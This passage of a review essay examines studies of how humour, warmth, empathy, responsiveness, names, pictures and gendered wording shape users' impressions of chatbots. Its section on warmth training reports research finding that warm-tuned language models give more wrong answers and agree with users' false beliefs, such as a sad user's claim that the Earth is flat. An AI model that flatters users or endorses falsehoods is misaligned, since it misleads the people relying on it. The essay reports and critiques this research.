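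It is less clear that this works when the teller is a chatbot. The same program announced that "we're putting on our shoes", although a program can't wear shoes. A user who thinks about that may find the friendliness hollow. A chatbot's joke about being a machine is at least based on something the user can accept as true.

Dregger and colleagues tested three kinds of joke separately. Participants asked a German-language chatbot for film recommendations. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a large language model from 2024, with one of five versions of its instructions: friendly jokes, aggressive jokes such as sarcasm and teasing, jokes at its own expense, a serious manner, or no instructions about personality. The last version is a useful control because it shows how the model behaves by default. The analysis covered 172 people, with 31 to 39 in each group.

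Users noticed the jokes. They gave all three joking versions higher scores for sense of humour than the other two. But the jokes didn't make them more satisfied:

| Version | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Serious | 3.69 |
| No personality instructions | 3.68 |
| Friendly jokes | 3.51 |
| Aggressive jokes | 2.77 |

Only the chatbot that made aggressive jokes differed significantly from the uninstructed version, and it scored about one standard deviation lower. It also produced less social presence than the friendly one. Dregger and colleagues report no significant gain from friendly or self-mocking jokes over the versions without jokes, and enjoyment of the conversation didn't differ significantly between any of the groups.

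A study with groups of this size could easily miss a modest benefit. The researchers also excluded 45 people whose conversations were too short or who finished too quickly. This is reasonable quality control, but if some of those people left because the jokes annoyed them, the results make the jokes look better than they were.

Sun and colleagues got a much more favourable result over a longer period. They divided 66 people into three groups, with a joking chatbot, a neutral one or no chatbot. Over ten days, each user had five conversations with their chatbot about becoming more active. The researchers wrote the neutral dialogue first, then had GPT-4 rewrite parts of it with friendly humour. They measured engagement with questions such as whether users wanted to continue working with the chatbot. It averaged 35.3 out of 50 with the joking version and 31.6 with the neutral one. Motivation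 to exercise hardly differed, but people with the joking chatbot walked an average of 8,349 steps a day, against 6,210 with the neutral chatbot and 6,466 with none.

A difference of over 2,000 steps a day seems like a lot to attribute to a few jokes. Daily counts varied about twice as much in the joking group as in the neutral one, so a few keen walkers may have raised the joking group's average. However, the joking group also walked more than it had in the week before the trial, which can't be explained by members who had always walked a lot. The other groups showed no significant change.

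A bigger problem is that the joking chatbot also gave users fun facts about exercise, some of which GPT-4 tailored to what they had written, and asked some questions differently. The neutral version asked what had motivated users to change their habits in the past, while the joking one asked what funny thing had got them moving. So the trial is evidence for a playful, informative and somewhat personal style. A third chatbot with the fun facts but no jokes would have helped to isolate the effect of humour.

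The two experiments may be compatible. Someone who wants a film recommendation already has a reason to finish the conversation, while someone who has promised to walk more may need a reason to open the app again. If humour helps mainly by bringing people back, a single conversation about films is unlikely to show the benefit.

Jokes can become tiresome with repeated use. *Self-initiated humour protocol* describes a pilot study of a joking chatbot that picked its lines from a fixed stock. Most participants liked the tone, but some phrases came to seem repetitive. The paper suggests letting users adjust how often the chatbot jokes. A language model can produce new jokes, which should help with repetition but not with unwelcome jokes.

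Mariacher, Schlögl and Monz (2021), in *Investigating Perceptions of Social Intelligence in Simulated Human-Chatbot Interactions*, found that users may accept only a few jokes and metaphors from a chatbot. In interviews, people who had chatted with simulated shopping bots said that jokes and metaphors made the conversation more natural and relaxed, but their opinion could quickly change from "nice and funny" to "annoying, dumb and ridiculous". They seemed less forgiving of a badly timed remark from a chatbot than from a human.

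### Warmth, competence and two kinds of empathy

Psychologists often describe first impressions of people in terms of warmth, meaning friendly intentions, and competence, meaning the ability to carry them out. They also divide empathy into a cognitive kind, working out what someone thinks or feels, and an affective kind, sharing the feeling. A chatbot expresses cognitive empathy when it writes "You probably wanted the mug in time for his birthday" and affective empathy when it writes "Oh no, that's heartbreaking". Both terms describe the chatbot's wording and needn't imply that it feels anything.

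Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied the warmth, competence, cognitive empathy and affective empathy of chatbots based on Google's Gemini 2.0. The 115 participants, whose average age was about 21, knew that they were talking to an AI. One group talked to chatbots with minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in all nine combinations. The other group talked to chatbots with the same range of cognitive and affective empathy. Each participant discussed one topic, such as biology or relationship advice, and rated the chatbot after every two exchanges.

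The table shows how much the ratings rose, on seven-point scales, when the instructions went from minimal to maximal:

| Quality | How humanlike the chatbot seemed | How much users trusted it |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No significant effect | +2.31 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No significant effect |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |

Competence had the largest effect on trust, and warmth had the largest effect on how humanlike users found the chatbot. This suggests that either trust or perceived humanlikeness can increase with little or no change in the other. Designers who want users to trust a chatbot should probably improve its answers before they adjust its tone.

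Most of the gains came from increasing warmth from minimal to medium. Users rated the maximally warm chatbot about a point warmer than the medium one, but not significantly more humanlike or trustworthy. Chatbots also seemed more humanlike, but not more trustworthy, when the conversation was about relationships or a healthy lifestyle than when it was about biology or history.

The instructions for cognitive empathy may have increased trust by making the chatbot's answers seem more capable, rather than by making users feel understood. Raising cognitive empathy from minimal to maximal increased users' ratings of the chatbot's cognitive empathy by only 0.31 points, but increased their ratings of its competence by 0.80. The instructions for affective empathy raised perceived cognitive empathy more than the cognitive instructions did.

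Warmth has a similar problem. The researchers' instructions to the model associated warmth with trustworthiness as well as friendliness, so some of the effect of warmth on trust may come from that definition.

Kadambi and colleagues also conclude that the most humanlike chatbots were both capable and kind, and that high warmth without competence made a chatbot seem less human. This may be true, but their main analysis doesn't support it well. Competence had no significant effect on human-likeness, either alone or in combination with warmth.

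The size of the effects also depends on the study design. Every participant used nine versions of the chatbot, so they could compare a cold one with the warm one they had just used. Dregger and colleagues gave each participant only one version because comparisons can exaggerate differences. Most people who use a shop's chatbot have no colder version to compare it with.

Mariacher and colleagues had earlier found that people using chatbots barely noticed such differences in wording. They wrote 89 German sentences for three shopping chatbots, one meant to sound authentic, one clear and one empathic, and 55 students rated the sentences. The empathic set got the highest average for empathy, but all three sets scored high on every quality. Then 18 people used the chatbots to buy shoes, book a flight and order groceries, while a researcher secretly chose the replies from the prepared sentences.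 After these conversations, the "clear" chatbot scored lowest of the three for clarity, and the "empathic" one lowest for empathy. Participants' preferences depended mostly on how quickly they could finish.

The two studies compared different things, so this result need not contradict the 2026 experiment. None of the three chatbots in Mariacher and colleagues' study was cold. Most participants found all three friendly and polite, so the study tested whether they could tell one pleasant manner from another. Kadambi and colleagues found their largest effects when they compared a pleasant manner with hardly any warmth. Their participants also had trouble telling the two kinds of empathy apart. A plausible reading of both studies is that people notice when warmth is missing but are bad at saying which kind they are getting.

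The tasks may also matter, since someone ordering spaghetti has little use for empathy. A study of 18 people is too small to rule out much, especially when the chatbot's sentences were scripted before large language models and couldn't adapt to what each customer had said.

### Measuring warm wording

Researchers who want to compare thousands of replies can't ask people to rate them all, so they use automatic measures. One of these, SocioT Warmth, comes from work by Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky in 2025. As Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, describe it, the measure uses GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate how likely a piece of text is after different openings. In simplified form, with one opening of each kind:

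warmth = log [ P(text after "The friend said") / P(text after "The stranger said") ]

A reply that is four times as likely to come from the friend as from the stranger scores log 4, or about 1.4. A reply that is equally likely from either scores zero, and one that better fits a stranger scores below zero. The score doesn't require a list of warm words, because GPT-2 learned from its training text how friends and strangers tend to talk.

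The measure combines content and style. "I'm so sorry" and "gonna" might both raise the score, the first because friends express concern and the second because they speak casually. It also scores each reply without the message it answers, so it can't account for whether the concern was appropriate. Automatic scores can differ from people's impressions, but human raters agreed that the models Ibrahim and colleagues had trained for warmth sounded warmer than the originals.

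Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) object in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that surface warmth is a shallow proxy for empathy. They trained separate evaluators on a wider range of texts and compared them with human preferences. The objection seems right, because an affectionate reply can still miss why the user is upset. But SocioT is useful for checking whether an attempt to make a model sound warmer has worked.

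### Does training for warmth make models less accurate?

People sometimes tell white lies to be kind. A language model learns from human text, so training it to sound kind might also make it less willing to correct people. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), published in *Nature*, tested this. The title of the 2025 version said that such training "makes" models less reliable, so the more cautious "can" in the final title is sensible.

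They started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4o rewrote each of the chatbot's replies to be warmer, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. The researchers then used these replies to fine-tune five models, which means training an existing model further on new examples. The models ranged from a small version of Llama, Meta's model family, to GPT-4o itself. Finally, they compared each model's answers before and after the training on questions with known answers:

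| Test | Average rise in error rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Disinformation and conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average. This is a substantial increase, since the original models made errors on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the test. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above this average and can only describe the worse cases.

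The gap grew when the user seemed vulnerable. When the user expressed sadness along with the question, the warm models made 11.9 points more errors than the originals. When the user stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points. Researchers call agreeing with a user's false belief sycophancy. In the paper's example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one says it is sorry and agrees that the Earth is flat.

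Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the small Llama model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Warm replies were shorter, but allowing for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. In the most important check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. Instructing models to be warm, without any training, also reduced accuracy, though less consistently.

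These checks are good evidence that the warm rewriting caused the damage, but they don't show which part of it was responsible. The warm style was a cue bundle, which Ibrahim and colleagues describe as a mixture of empathy, inclusive pronouns, informal wording and validating language. Validation seems the most likely cause, because a model that learns to tell people their feelings make sense might also tell them their beliefs do. It is harder to see why writing "you'll" instead of "you will" would lead to more medical errors. Training one model on contractions and slang, and another on validation in formal language, would help to separate the effects of informal wording and validation.

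### The reply, and warmth in the right places

Shi and colleagues argue that the main culprit is the conversations, not the warmth. ChatGPT conversations are long and rambling compared with test questions, so training on them may make a model worse at the tests whatever the tone. To check this, they rebuilt the dataset on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three models on both the warm replies and the untouched originals. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, on the four benchmarks that Ibrahim and colleagues had used:

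| Benchmark | Llama: original / warm | Qwen: original / warm | DeepSeek: original / warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| Common falsehoods | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| Medical knowledge | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |
| Honesty under pressure | −16 / −8 | +32 / +34 | −26 / −11 |

The warm replies came out worse than the original replies in only four of the twelve comparisons and better in seven. This seriously challenges the claim that warmth is what makes such training harmful, because if warmth were the whole problem, the original replies should have done little harm.

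It is also hard to reconcile with the cold-style control, in which training on the same kind of conversations did little or no harm. But Ibrahim and colleagues' control used replies rewritten in a direct style, while Shi and colleagues' control used ChatGPT's own replies and about ten times as many conversations. Training on direct answers may prepare a model better for factual tests than training on ordinary chat, which would make warm training look worse by comparison.

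Some of Shi and colleagues' results don't fit their abstract well. They write in the abstract that warmth isn't the root cause, but later attribute the losses to both the training conversations and the tone. In a second experiment, they trained models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. Some models learned to answer everything warmly, while others learned to match their tone to the subject, such as direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. On the test of honesty under pressure, the three uniformly warm models lost 23, 9 and 13 points, while the same models trained with a varied tone lost 8, gained 20 and lost 6. The test has only 125 questions, but the uniformly warm version did worse in all three cases, and unsuitable training conversations can't explain that difference.

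Changing only the instructions, without any training, also affected the models' scores. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm all the time cut its trivia score from 73% to 62%, while telling it to save its warmth for emotional content produced its best trivia score. But telling Llama to be warm all the time raised its mathematics score from 39% to 65%. Shi and colleagues suggest that the detailed prompt gave the model a structure for reasoning. Instructions about tone can therefore change a model's accuracy for reasons that have little to do with tone.

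Both sides are probably partly right. Further training on casual conversations can make a model less accurate even without added warmth, and warmth in every answer can reduce accuracy further. The models in both papers were fairly small or dated from 2024, and Ibrahim and colleagues accept that companies may use more sophisticated training. It is therefore uncertain how much accuracy current commercial chatbots lose.

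Users may not want the same tone in every conversation. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people sliders to adjust a chatbot's personality while they discussed a stressful deadline, a nightmare and a difficult team project. People wanted different personalities for different tasks, although they generally valued decency, engagement and usefulness.

Putting accuracy ahead of warmth can make chatbots withhold validation that users deserve. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 390 conversations that encouraged sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserved some validation. An instruction to put accuracy first made every model less sycophantic, but the models also failed more often to give deserved validation, and about half of these new failures were severe. In a smaller test with four models, an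 accuracy instruction that explicitly allowed warmth still increased these failures in two. Nearly all the sycophancy appeared after the first reply, so single-question tests, like most of those above, could miss much of it.

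## Responsiveness to what the user has said

Many of the cues that make a chatbot sound warm are the same for every user, but to seem attentive, it has to show that its replies depend on what the particular user has written. Communication researchers call this dependence message contingency. *Theoretical Importance of Contingency in Human-Computer Interaction* (Sundar, Bellur and colleagues, 2016) counts a reply as fully contingent when it depends on both the user's last message and earlier ones, so that the conversation forms a thread.

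### Low, medium and high contingency

Suppose a customer tells an outdoor shop's chatbot that she needs a tent for herself and two children, for a trip to Scotland in October. The chatbot asks about her budget, and she answers that she has about £200. The fourth turn belongs to the chatbot, which could reply in any of these ways:

| Contingency | The chatbot's reply | What the reply depends on |
|---|---|---|
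| Low | "We stock tents for every occasion. Please see our catalogue." | Only the general topic |
| Medium | "These four tents cost less than £200." | Her last message |
| High | "Only one tent under £200 sleeps three and can cope with Scottish rain in October." | Her last message and her first |

A rough test of a reply's contingency is to change one of the customer's messages and see whether the reply still fits. The medium-contingency reply would suit someone going to Spain alone in July, but the high-contingency reply wouldn't. The high-contingency reply is also more useful, which makes contingency hard to study, because a customer may prefer that reply either because she feels the chatbot listened or just because it helps her choose a tent that will keep her dry.

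Users also have to notice the contingency. If the chatbot left the two-person tents off its list, the customer might never realise that it had used her first message. Sundar and colleagues therefore measured perceived contingency, the extent to which users believe that a system's output is based on what they entered before. In their experiment, 110 people used one of five versions of a film search website. Three displayed different amounts of the user's search history, and two offered a live chat, supposedly with either a human or a machine. Displaying the history increased perceived contingency. The chat made the site seem more interactive overall but had little effect on perceived contingency.

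### Responsiveness without lifelikeness

A friendly chatbot could have answered the customer with "Hi, I'm Robin and I adore camping! What a day for an adventure 🏕️". This reply has a name, a feeling and an emoji, but doesn't answer her question. A plain chatbot could have written "3 people, October, under £200: 1 result." This reply sounds mechanical, but it uses everything she said. The first chatbot would probably seem more lifelike and the second more responsive, which suggests that lifelikeness and responsiveness are separate impressions.

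The two impressions can still affect each other. In a series of studies with 450 participants, Schuetzler, Grimes and Giboney found that chatbots with more conversational skill had more social presence and seemed more human. Their chatbots predate current language models, and skill meant giving replies tailored to the user and varied in wording. The researchers at first thought that a chatbot couldn't tailor its replies without also varying them, and they tested tailored replies without varied wording only after a reviewer objected. The reverse influence is probably weaker, because an emoji isn't evidence that the chatbot has processed the question.

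*Talking health with a machine* (2016) describes an experiment with 172 people that varied contingency and tone separately in an online health tool. An informal tone made people think they were at lower relative risk of health problems. Contingent messages improved people's health attitudes and intentions to the extent that they noticed the contingency. This is roughly what one would expect if users perceive tone and attention as different things.

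Lew and Walther (2023), in *Social Scripts and Expectancy Violations*, varied contingency without making the more contingent replies much more useful. They showed 258 Americans a simulated chat between a shoe shop's representative and a customer who had moved to Singapore and couldn't find size 10E. The less contingent representative said it couldn't see the stock "for every region" and suggested he try his local team. The more contingent one said it couldn't see the stock for Singapore, so it didn't know about a 10E. Neither reply solved his problem, and the less contingent one arguably gave better advice.

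Contingent replies helped only when they were fast. The representative that gave contingent replies after 8 seconds scored 5.13 out of 7 for competence, while the slow or less contingent versions scored between 3.92 and 4.13. Ratings of trustworthiness and goodwill followed the same pattern. Users may not clearly distinguish speed from attention, and researchers at Penn State counted swift replies that match the user's queries as a single quality, high interactivity. But the slow chats also took about six minutes to watch, so some participants may have stopped caring about the details.

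Lew and Walther told some participants that the representative was a human and others that it was a chatbot. This made no significant difference to credibility, but people found the "human" more socially attractive, by 4.06 to 3.30. A chatbot that followed the conversation could therefore seem as competent as a person but less appealing as a potential friend. The effect of contingency is harder to isolate, because the more contingent representative also acknowledged the customer's disappointment. Participants also only watched someone else's conversation.

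*Chatbot vs. human* (Klein and Utz, 2024) reports three online experiments on chats with study advisers. The individual experiments did not clearly support the hypotheses, so Klein and Utz pooled them and found that responsive conversational features made advisers more likeable, warmer and more satisfying to deal with. Pooling can reveal an effect that small studies miss, but it is weaker evidence when researchers choose it after seeing unclear results.

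### What users notice

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, let users name the cues themselves. In the first of their two studies, conducted in 2024, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes. They used their own languages and discussed everyday subjects such as food. Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim human characteristics.

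Participants then wrote about anything specific that had made them feel they were, or were not, talking to a human. They also rated the chatbot on five-point scales. The table shows how many people mentioned each aspect and, where the researchers included it as a scale, how many gave the chatbot one of the top two ratings:

| Aspect | Mentioned it | Rated the chatbot as having it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation flow | 32.1% | No scale |
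| Understanding the user's perspective | 24.4% | No scale |
| Response speed | 22.5% | No scale |
| Authenticity | 18.4% | No scale |
| Intelligence | 8.8% | 90% |
| Empathy | 5.5% | 78% |
| Consciousness | Under 0.5% | 75% |

Fewer than 0.5% mentioned a soul, morality or warmth. The most common answers are mostly about how the exchange went, and understanding the user's perspective is close to responsiveness as defined here. However, the percentages include complaints. Someone who wrote that the instant replies felt robotic counts towards the 22.5% for speed. The figures therefore show what people noticed when judging whether the chatbot seemed human, not how often each aspect made it seem human.

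The counts are also rough. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted the answers into 38 categories. Two researchers who sorted a sample of 100 by hand agreed only weakly, with an average kappa of 0.28, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Rare categories pulled that average down. The model scored 0.53 out of 1 against their combined labels. The difference between 24.4% and 22.5% is too small to rely on, but sorting errors probably can't explain the gap between conversation flow and consciousness.

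Although almost nobody brought up consciousness, 75% of participants rated the chatbot as conscious. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that the rating scale may have given people the idea. This seems plausible, since few people think about consciousness while discussing everyday topics such as dinner. The researchers conclude that people see chatbots as human because of how chatbots write and respond, not because they seem sentient.

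Users who didn't mention consciousness in their open answers may still think the chatbot has it. The researchers asked what specifically created the impression, and consciousness is more like a conclusion drawn from cues than a cue itself. Similarly, 90% rated the chatbot as intelligent but only 8.8% mentioned intelligence, and it would be odd to infer that the rest didn't mean their ratings.

"Conscious" can also mean something weaker, such as aware of what is going on in the conversation. Some users might have chosen a high rating because they felt that the chatbot was following what they said. The 75% would then partly measure responsiveness, which would fit the second study's finding that more humanlike design didn't significantly change this rating. It would help to ask users separately whether the chatbot has experiences and whether it keeps track of what they say. Until someone does,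 neither the 75% nor the 0.5% is good evidence of whether most users believe chatbots have an inner life.

Ratings of human-likeness also varied between countries, averaging 3.98 out of 5 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, but 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Results from American or German participants, such as Lew and Walther's, may therefore not hold elsewhere.

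### Repeating what the user said

An easy way to make a chatbot look attentive is to have it repeat the user's words. Heppner, Schiffhauer and Seelmeyer tested this in *Conveying chatbot personality through conversational cues in social media messages*, the 2024 vignette study mentioned earlier. Each participant read nine Twitter-style posts, each with a chatbot's reply. In one post, a user complained that a new graphics card was making an unbearable noise. The plain reply explained that some cards whine under heavy load and that the noise is harmless. The social version began with "Oh no! I'm sorry to hear that." The responsive version began by asking, "Your graphics card is making an unbearable noise?", and a fourth version did both.

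| Average rating out of 7 | Plain | Social | Responsive | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 2.29 | 3.84 | 2.63 | 3.57 |
| Agreeableness | 3.95 | 4.90 | 3.67 | 3.94 |
| Openness | 2.86 | 3.97 | 3.58 | 3.51 |
| Neuroticism | 1.76 | 2.29 | 2.34 | 2.60 |
| Human-likeness | 2.76 | 3.58 | 2.85 | 3.18 |

Social wording raised all five ratings. Responsive wording on its own significantly changed only neuroticism, perhaps because a bot that checks what it has just read sounds unsure of itself. Combining the two cancelled some of the benefits of social wording. Agreeableness fell back to the plain bot's level, and openness and human-likeness were no longer significantly above it, but warmth stayed high. The result for agreeableness is uncertain because answers to the two questions that measured it weren't very consistent with each other.

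The experiment by Heppner and colleagues suggests that announcing attention adds little when the answer already demonstrates it. It does not show that responsiveness hardly matters, because even the plain reply responded to what the user had said, explaining the noise to someone who had complained about it. The added question only signalled that the bot had read the post, and after nine such replies it must have sounded mechanical. Heppner and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

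A good paraphrase may do more than a near-copy of the user's words, because it shows that the listener understood the message and didn't just receive it. Near-copies worked for ELIZA in the role of a therapist. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an AI interviewed 15 students by voice. The students felt listened to when it paraphrased the content of their answers, but not when it offered generic filler.

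Asking for clarification can also help. In *PAIR* (2026), a study of an emotional support agent that used more than text, 14 participants valued the agent's clarifying and follow-up questions, although one felt that they weren't on the right track. Users rated how well it understood them at an average of 5.45 out of 7. These ratings had little relation to how accurately the system had estimated their emotions, because users never saw the estimates and could judge only the conversation. A chatbot that asks good questions can therefore leave people feeling understood even if it has misread their emotions.

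### Sharing the user's personality

A chatbot can also suit a particular user by resembling them. Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments, reported in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*. Each participant chatted with two versions of a language model, named Pat and Alex, and rated how connected they felt to each.

One experiment compared an anxious chatbot with a calm one. The 89 participants generally preferred the calm version, but more anxious people connected more with the anxious version than less anxious people did. Another experiment, with 97 participants, found the same pattern for extroverts and an extroverted chatbot. The experiments found no sign that calm people connected more with the calm chatbot, or introverts with the introverted one. Castiello and colleagues suggest that calmness and introversion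 are hard to convey in a short chat, which seems right, since a calm person may have less to say about being calm.

In the third experiment, the researchers measured the personalities of 100 people and instructed GPT-4.1 to imitate each person's profile or its exact opposite. People felt closer to the chatbot with a personality like their own, by about 0.57 standard deviations, and 64% preferred it.

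This result may partly reflect how pleasant the mirroring chatbot was, rather than its similarity to the user. It wrote far more positive messages than the opposite chatbot, and agreeable people showed the strongest preference for it. An agreeable person's opposite chatbot was disagreeable, which most people would like less whatever their own personality. A fairer test would compare the mirroring chatbot with an equally pleasant one that mirrored someone else. The experiment on anxiety avoids this problem because its matching chatbot was the gloomier one.

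The measure of connection is also biased towards the hypothesis. Two of its six questions asked whether the chatbot felt similar to or different from the participant, so people who noticed the match but didn't care about it could still score higher. In the first two experiments, the researchers also told participants that the study was testing whether they would get along with the AI if it were a real person. That encourages people to compare personalities, which a customer asking about tents may never do.

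Matching a user's personality (trait matching) differs from responding to what the user says (message contingency). The mirroring chatbot's personality was based on a questionnaire that the user had filled in beforehand, so the chatbot could have sounded like her while ignoring what she asked. It might still have made her feel understood, which one of the six questions measured. A high score on that question can therefore come from a similar personality as well as from responsive replies.

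### When contingency is the default

A large language model normally receives the conversation so far along with each new message, so its replies can draw on all of it without anyone scripting them. In their first two experiments, Castiello and colleagues gave GPT-4 only its instructions and the last eight turns, partly to keep it from drifting towards the participant's way of writing.

Some earlier findings are now harder to apply. Before their main experiment, Lew and Walther asked 97 Americans how much they expected individual, contingent replies from a salesperson and from a chatbot. The averages were 5.76 out of 7 for the salesperson and 4.26 for the chatbot. They published this in 2022, before ChatGPT, and users' expectations have probably risen since. An experimenter who wants a chatbot with low contingency today may have to make a working one respond poorly, and the comparison would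 then mainly measure how much people dislike a fault.

Comparisons would be more useful between chatbots that all follow the conversation but use it differently. A chatbot can bring up the right detail or a trivial one, and it can remember a user the following week or start again. It can also follow an answer without showing curiosity about it. Zhang and colleagues classified 428 turns by their AI interviewer, which ran on a voice version of GPT-4o with simple instructions. Bare acknowledgements made up 27.1% of the turns, and requests for an example or more detail made up 4.9%.

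Users may value a chatbot's responsiveness even when they know it was designed. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 22 users talked to a chatbot called Day. When one gave curt answers, it replied, "Give me some more, please," which surprised her. Users later learned that Day's persistence was deliberate design and not real curiosity. Three of them laughed at themselves for having changed their behaviour to influence it, but 16 still thought it had adapted to them. They weren't necessarily fooled, because a chatbot that asks for more after a short answer is responding to that answer, even if it isn't curious.

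## Names, profile pictures and emojis

A customer who opens a bank's chat window sees a name, and often a picture, before the chatbot answers. From these she can guess whether she is dealing with a person or a program, and perhaps a gender and an age. Emojis come later, inside the messages, and mostly suggest a feeling or a tone. The emoji in "We've blocked your card 😟" seems to express concern. Others only illustrate the words, as in "We've blocked your card 🔒".

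A chatbot's name and picture usually stay the same whatever the customer says, but an emoji can make the chatbot seem responsive if it fits the customer's last message, as a worried face does after "my wallet's gone". A smiley at the end of every reply is decoration because it doesn't depend on what the customer said.

### "David" and "bot#156"

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) varied a chatbot's name, picture and style of communication separately. They asked 1,256 people, mostly Americans, to get investment advice from a simulated financial adviser. Its name was either "bot#156" or "David", and its picture was either a computer or a photo of a human. Its style was either distant and procedural or friendly, with small talk. Each participant used one of the eight resulting versions.

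Participants then rated how humanlike the adviser seemed on a seven-point scale. The friendly style raised the average from 3.71 to 4.00, and the photo raised it from 3.75 to 3.95, a borderline result (p = .050). The name made almost no difference (3.85 without it, 3.86 with it). A name may no longer suggest a person because people have seen so many chatbots with first names.

Even the friendly style, which combined wording, waiting times and "thinking" dots, had a small effect. The differences between the eight versions explained only 1.6% of the variation in the ratings.

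None of the three cues significantly changed people's cognitive trust in the adviser (trust in its competence and reliability) or their affective trust (trust in its warmth and goodwill).

Reani and colleagues compared people who found the adviser more humanlike with people who found it less so, regardless of which version they had used. Those who found it more humanlike trusted it more, and people with more cognitive trust saw less risk in following its advice. The researchers conclude that anthropomorphism indirectly reduces perceived risk by increasing trust. They didn't report whether each cue changed perceived risk.

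This conclusion is weak evidence about names and photos. The researchers randomly assigned which version of the adviser people used, but not how humanlike people found it. Someone who already likes chatbots may rate one as both humanlike and trustworthy.

The indirect effect would also be tiny. By the paper's estimates, the 0.29 points from the friendly style would add about 0.06 points of cognitive trust, which would lower perceived risk by about 0.02 points out of 7. Overall, though, people who found the adviser more humanlike rated the investment as slightly riskier, and this link was strongest among those who said they knew a lot about finance.

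### Appearance in the health care experiment

The health care experiment that compared "Xiaoling" with "service assistant" also varied the chatbot's appearance. Li, Luximon and Zhang (2023), in *The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues on Patients’ Perceived Anthropomorphism*, showed 103 people six videos, each about a minute long, of a patient describing mild symptoms such as a cough. The chatbot had no picture, a still portrait or an animated cartoon face that smiled and winked. Each appearance was used in two videos, one with humanlike wording and one with machine-like wording.

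Humanlike wording had a much larger effect than the still portrait. It raised mindful anthropomorphism, the direct judgement that the chatbot is humanlike, from 3.76 to 4.83 out of 7, while the portrait raised it from 4.04 to 4.27. Humanlike wording also raised mindless anthropomorphism, measured by words such as "friendly" and "likable", from 4.57 to 5.60. The portrait made no significant difference overall to mindless anthropomorphism or social presence.

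The portrait seemed to raise mindless anthropomorphism when the wording was machine-like, from 4.20 to 4.52. With humanlike wording, the score was 5.50 without the portrait and 5.49 with it. That score seems to have had room to rise, since the animated face reached 5.81 with the same wording.

Li and colleagues advise designers who can't provide an animated face to concentrate on humanlike wording. This seems sensible, but their results don't support their suggestion that the interaction between picture and wording applies to social presence too. The interaction was significant only for mindless anthropomorphism.

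The wording conditions also differed in the chatbot's name, so "Xiaoling" may explain part of the rise in humanlikeness, though only a small part if its effect was similar to that of "David". A bigger reason for caution is that every participant watched all six versions, which can exaggerate the differences between them.

### Gender

Reani and colleagues used the name "David", which is usually a man's, and didn't test a female or neutral name, so their results can't show whether a chatbot's apparent gender matters. Zogaj and colleagues (2023) found that people were more inclined to buy when the chatbot's designed gender matched their own, as cited in Pescatore and Farace's *The effect of non-facial emojis-text congruency on user satisfaction in chatbot interactions* (2025). If so, neither a male nor a female name would be best for everyone.

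A chatbot with a neutral name and a blank icon may still seem gendered, because people also infer gender from wording. Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *A Cracked Mirror*, tested this with 1,060 American adults, who knew they were talking to AI. Each had five three-minute chats with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. The researchers secretly instructed the model to perform one of seven levels of gender, from "very masculine" (0) to "very feminine" (6), and participants rated it on the same scale.

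The ratings followed the instructions, but were less extreme. Models with feminine instructions wrote longer replies with words such as "aww" and "sweetie", while those with masculine instructions wrote shorter, more direct replies. Under masculine instructions, chats about sport seemed more masculine than chats about relationships. One participant found a chatbot with "very feminine" instructions still a little masculine, because its replies showed knowledge of mixed martial arts and reminded them of their husband or brother.

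When the instructions said "neither masculine nor feminine", the average rating was 2.73, slightly on the masculine side of the midpoint. Fadaei and colleagues point out that this isn't the models' default, since the instructions asked for neutrality. The rating also isn't evidence that people think about a chatbot's gender without being asked.

In some languages, a chatbot can hardly talk about itself without suggesting a gender. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) describes a menstrual health chatbot that used Roman Urdu (Urdu written in Latin letters). The designers hadn't asked for a gendered persona, but the chatbot used feminine grammatical forms for itself. One user had hesitated to ask personal questions because she didn't know whether it was male or female, and she felt more comfortable once she decided it was female. A female name might have reassured her before she typed anything.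 Other users described the chatbot as a robot or a genderless machine, so her reaction may not be typical.

None of this isolates the effect of a gendered name or picture. A good test would run the same conversations under male, female and neutral names with matching pictures, on both a technical and a personal subject. Fadaei and colleagues summarise earlier research in which people associated female-coded systems with warmth and preferred male-coded ones for technical tasks, so an experiment on only one subject could easily mislead researchers about others.

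### Emojis and sympathy for a chatbot

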